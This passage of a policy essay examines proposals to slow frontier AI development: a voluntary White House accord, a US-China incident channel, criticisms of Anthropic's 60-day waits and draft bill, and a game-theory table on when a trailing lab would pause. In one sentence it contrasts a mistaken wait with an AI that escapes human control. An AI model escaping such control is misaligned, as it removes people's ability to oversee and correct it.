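Amodei's second and third steps depend on governments, and the American government acted on both that September. On the 29th, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

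The accord is a weak way to coordinate a slowdown because a company that pauses under it gets no promise that the other signatories will pause too. But an outside auditor trusted by all six companies could confirm that one of them had really stopped a run, while keeping its methods secret from the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both lack such a check. The accord evidently hadn't provided one by November, when OpenAI was still complaining that it didn't know what standards its rivals followed.

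A few days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced two arrangements with China, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The reporting channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters a great deal if either is considering sabotage. Neither government could use it to check whether the other had paused training, because it doesn't show how fast the other's training is going.

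China's public reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against fearmongering and vicious competition, and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The reaction is understandable, since Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while also asking Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. At the end of November he welcomed the incident hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but his proposed law would bind only American companies and doesn't depend on any agreement with China.

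### Objections to pacing

Several critics complain that pacing protects incumbents. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily pay for evaluators, government testing and a 60-day wait, while a challenger would have far less money to cover the same costs. According to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, although today's frontier runs use about 10^27. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26. Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A threshold at 1 percent of the compute used in frontier runs doesn't fit that description very well, but lawmakers could easily raise it.

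Another leaked document gives critics better grounds for suspicion. Anthropic had pitched a 37-page draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Six weeks after Politico reported on the draft, Amodei publicly asked for an agency that could block models without an imminent risk, and for a federal law that mostly left states free to go further. He may have changed his mind under criticism, or the company may ask for less in private than its chief executive does in public.

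The objection about China depends partly on how long the American lead would last. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and lose no time, 60-day waits that bind only American companies would use up the lead after three and a half new models. Hot Air reports that one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. It also mentions a road map to recursive self-improvement that 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities posted in September. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. The lead would also last longer than three and a half models if ChinaTalk and Kokotajlo are right that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models.

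In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency could set its thresholds badly, or a president could use it to favour one company. Amodei's plan does define an administrative process for blocking a model, which would give a company a basis for appeal. A mistaken 60-day wait is also easier to recover from than an AI that escapes human control. But these points don't justify a power to block training indefinitely, because an official could use it to choose which company wins.

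The remaining objection is that voluntary restraint fails as soon as anyone declines to take part. While OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their pauses, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also kept selling models, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Amodei partly agrees with the objection. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants a law for that reason.

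Congressman Greg Casar thinks even the law would not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop immediately, whatever its rivals do, and use the occasion to raise awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against that position, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have criticised Alexander's argument.

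One reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with rough numbers. The reader assumed an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if Anthropic gets to superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the others hurry. If its competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points no matter who wins, stopping is better, even if Anthropic is right about being the safest developer. Other companies can also use the same argument to justify staying in the race.

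### When a trailing developer would agree to wait

B has the most to lose from waiting if it expects A to shut it down or buy it for next to nothing. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of a disaster is 30 percent if neither A nor B waits, 20 percent if only one does and 10 percent if both do. B's chance of finishing first is 20 percent if both or neither wait, 5 percent if only B waits and 50 percent if only A waits. A safe win is worth 1 to B and a disaster 0. The first column gives the value of a safe second place, which is 1 minus enmity in the 2013 model.

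| Value of second place | Neither waits | Only B waits | Both wait | Only A waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A closes B) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (B gets a fair price) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 (B survives and does well) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

If B expects to be closed, waiting alone is a terrible choice because it gives up most of B's only chance of getting anything. At 0.5, waiting alone and racing are equally good for B. Above 0.5, B prefers to wait even if A races, because a safe victory for A is worth more to B than a small increase in B's own odds of winning.

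In every row, B prefers a common pause to a race, because the pause makes a disaster less likely without changing B's odds of winning. A developer that fears closure can therefore, without hypocrisy, support a pause for everyone while refusing to pause alone.

But in the first two rows, B does even better if A waits and B secretly doesn't. B stops being tempted to cheat only when second place is worth more than about 0.69. Below that, a pause needs inspectors, and they have to be more intrusive the worse B expects to do if it loses. A leader that wants a pause it can trust could spend money to make second place worth more to B, which may be cheaper than watching every data centre B might use.

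A common waiting period keeps B as far behind A as it was. A capability limit, like the ones OpenAI proposes, stops A first and lets B catch up until it reaches the same limit, provided B can afford the safeguards. B should therefore prefer a limit, while A should prefer a waiting period unless it fears a disaster enough to give up its lead. B would also reject a pause whose costs ruined its chances of winning, unless it valued second place enough. If second place is worth nothing to B, it needs at least a 16 percent chance of finishing first under the pause to prefer it to racing. If second place is worth 0.5, B gains from the pause even with no chance of winning.
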